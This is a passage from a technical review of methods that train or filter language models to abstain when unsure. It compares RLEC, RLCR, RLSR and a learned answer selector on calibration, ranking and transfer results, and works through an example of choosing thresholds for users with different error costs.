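| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

At about 31% coverage, 14.5% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 25.7% for the reinforcement-learning version with one threshold per question. The selector also beat the calibrated filter at the 0.65 threshold, where both released about 40% of the answers, but 16.2% of the selector's were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's.

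The two P(True) rows show the effect of rescaling on real data. Calibration didn't change the order of the answers, so AUROC stayed at 0.779, but the Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189. Utility went from negative to positive because calibration moved the threshold to a better place in that order. The selector improved the order, raising AUROC to 0.852. A simple formula that could only rescale P(True) brought no gain when fitted to the same 8,000 labels, so the selector's improvement came from learning from the text of the questions and answers.

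The reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive because they varied too much between seeds. Making the reward depend on the stated threshold, instead of using a fixed penalty, changed utility by +0.051, +0.075 and −0.019 in the three runs, and the 99% interval for the average ran from −0.022 to +0.084. The selector's gain over the calibrated filter was more consistent, between 0.016 and 0.020 every time.

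Training was also short, with 504 questions and 252 updates per run. As with RLEC at b = 1, a group of responses without an abstention gave no training signal about the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about 2 points, whether or not the reward depended on the threshold.

These runs therefore provide little evidence about what longer training could achieve. RLEC used 30,000 questions, and its models did learn to respond to the target. The selector took much less time, 1.9 hours for three runs against 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs, but it adds a scoring step to every answer.

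Grading by exact match could also have distorted the comparison. One annotator, who reviewed 150 responses with ChatGPT's help, found 40 correct answers that had been marked wrong. Correcting these labels hardly changed the selector's lead over the filter on TriviaQA.

### Rewarding the order of the answers

If filtering depends only on how answers rank by confidence, a developer can reward that ranking directly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLSR, a method that bases its reward on the area under the risk–coverage curve. RLSR pools 1,536 sampled responses to 48 questions and ranks them by stated confidence. Each response's reward is a weight set by its rank, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong.

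An answer's weight in the curve is the sum of its shares of the released answers at each coverage level. With four answers, the most confident one is released at every level, so its weight is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08. The least confident one is released only at full coverage, so its weight is 0.25. An error in the most confident answer therefore counts about eight times as much as an error in the least confident one.

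This reward doesn't encourage the model to state true probabilities. An answer with probability q of being right and weight α has an expected reward of α(2q − 1). Whenever q is above 0.5, moving the answer up the ranking increases the expected reward, even if the model's stated confidence already exceeds q.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The first four columns of results come from two HotpotQA test sets and the last two from six other datasets.

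| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy, most confident 10% | Accuracy, most confident 50% | AURC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.41 | 0.28 |

RLCR had by far the lowest ECE on HotpotQA, but RLSR was more accurate at each coverage level. When the models answered every question, RLSR's error rate was usually similar to or slightly higher than the other methods', so its lower AURC came from ranking answers better by confidence. After training on mathematics, RLSR's lead was smaller, with an AURC of 0.24 against 0.26 for RLCR.

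Part of the HotpotQA lead may reflect a weak RLCR baseline. The baseline's most confident tenth of answers was only 3 points more accurate than its most confident half. Damani and colleagues' own RLCR model ranked HotpotQA answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.69, although the test questions were different.

Luo and colleagues also looked only at questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 on the right answers and 0.52 on the wrong ones, while RLCR's was 0.45 and 0.39. This comparison removes differences in accuracy, but the gap between averages doesn't measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Rescaling RLCR's confidence could widen its gap without making it a better filter.

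### Confidence as a sign of commitment

Filtering answers by stated confidence assumes the stated confidence reflects whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in eight models that had no special confidence training. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The first prompt didn't mention that choice.

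Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no such gap. In the four models that answered without a reasoning trace, token probabilities also identified correct answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62–0.80 against 0.51–0.68.

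The gap could arise even if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, because confidence will predict abstention very well if a model simply abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects the model's willingness to commit to an answer, although token probabilities may miss some of the model's evidence.

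For an untrained model, a filter on stated confidence may therefore repeat many of the mistakes the model would make if it decided for itself when to abstain. RLCR and RLSR link confidence to correctness during training, which should weaken this effect, but Kumaran didn't test models trained this way.

### Transfer to new questions

On six datasets outside its training, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model still had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.21, but this was about seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. The separate classifier, which had nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA, had an ECE of 0.24. The base model had 0.40, and the model trained only for correctness had 0.46.

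The evidence on ranking is mixed. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR raised average AUROC on those datasets from 0.54 to 0.68, while the classifier reached only 0.58. They suggest that RLCR may transfer better because one model solves the problem and judges the solution, or because its confidence had to keep adapting as its accuracy improved. In Luo and colleagues' replication, however, RLCR almost halved the base model's ECE on other datasets but had a slightly worse AURC (0.46 against 0.44). A lower ECE on new questions therefore does not guarantee that a filter will work better on them.

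Both designs failed on factual recall. On SimpleQA Verified, the 30-billion-parameter RLCR model and RLEC both fell short of their targets by about 37 points on average. A model that answered every question and got 9% right would miss by the same amount, and both models got 8–9% right when they had to answer, so withholding answers barely raised their accuracy. RLEC still lost much less utility (−0.132 against −0.311) because it answered fewer questions.

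The answer selector also lost its advantage over abstaining when it was moved from TriviaQA to NaturalQuestions. Its average utility was −0.012, better than the calibrated filter's −0.031 but below the 0 from never answering. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but the probabilities it had learned on TriviaQA were too high. At a threshold of 0.65, 45.7% of its released answers were wrong, and any error rate above 35% loses points. Some of these errors may have been correct answers that the exact-match grader rejected. After the partial review of the grading, utility rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering was better or worse than abstaining.

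Luo and colleagues tried to guarantee that at least 75% of released answers to medical exam questions were right, using models trained on HotpotQA. They chose each confidence threshold to meet that target on 1,272 questions, then applied it to 1,273 new ones. The correctness-only model couldn't reach 75% at any threshold. A standard recalibration didn't help because it kept the answers in the same order of confidence.

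RLCR's released answers were 81.0% accurate on the first set but only 72.2% on the second, while RLSR's were 78.9% accurate on both. These percentages are based on very few answers. On the second set, RLCR released 18 answers (1.4% of the set) and got 13 right, when 14 would have met the target. RLSR released about 38. The test shows how much a strict target can reduce coverage on unfamiliar questions, but it is weak evidence that RLSR's threshold transfers better.

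### A choice for two users

Suppose two users each gain 1 point for a right answer, but one loses 1 point for a wrong answer and the other loses 9. In the 100-answer example, the first user should withhold only the 20 least confident answers, fewer than half of which are right. That leaves 60 right and 20 wrong, for a score of 40. The second user should accept only the 20 most confident answers, of which 19 are right and 1 is wrong, for a score of 19 − 9 = 10. Accepting the next 20 would add 17 right answers and 3 wrong ones, reducing the score to 0.

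*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also reports results for 200 TriviaQA questions at six thresholds, which allow the same calculation with real models. The first user's ideal threshold is 0.5, but the lowest tested was 0.60. The second user's ideal threshold is 0.90. Scores are points per 100 questions.

| Method and threshold | Coverage | Wrong ÷ answered | Score, 1 lost per error | Score, 9 lost per error |
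|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, three thresholds, 0.60 | 29.8% | 26.8% | 14 | −50 |
| Same, 0.90 | 26.5% | 23.9% | 14 | −37 |
| Calibrated filter, 0.60 | 46.5% | 22.6% | 25 | −59 |
| Same, 0.90 | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Learned selector, 0.60 | 45.7% | 16.1% | 31 | −28 |
| Same, 0.90 | 10.3% | 1.6% | 10 | 9 |

The first user gains from every method that answers, so either design works. They should first make the model answer a sample of their own questions. If it gets well over half right, answering everything already scores above zero, and abstention is worth adding only if the least confident answers are wrong more often than right. A small sample may be enough to check this. To see whether a model trained to abstain does so too often, the user needs counts of its right and wrong answers, plus forced answers to the questions it declines.

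For the second user, only the selector at 0.90 scores above zero, and that result is based on one error in about 62 answers from three runs on the same questions. On 200 NaturalQuestions items, this user would lose about 6 points per 100 questions at the same setting, while the first user would still gain about 4 with the selector at 0.60. The second user also can't rely on a target written in the prompt. At a target of 0.9, only 81% of the 4-billion-parameter RLEC model's answers were right, which would lose this user 90 points per 100 answers.

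The second user must check that the error rate among the most confident answers to their own questions is below 10%. If the questions are a random sample, 29 released answers with no errors would establish this with 95% confidence, or 46 with one error. At 10% coverage, the user would need to label roughly 290 to 460 questions. The user should first choose the threshold on a separate set of questions, because trying several thresholds on the same answers makes the best one look safer than it is.
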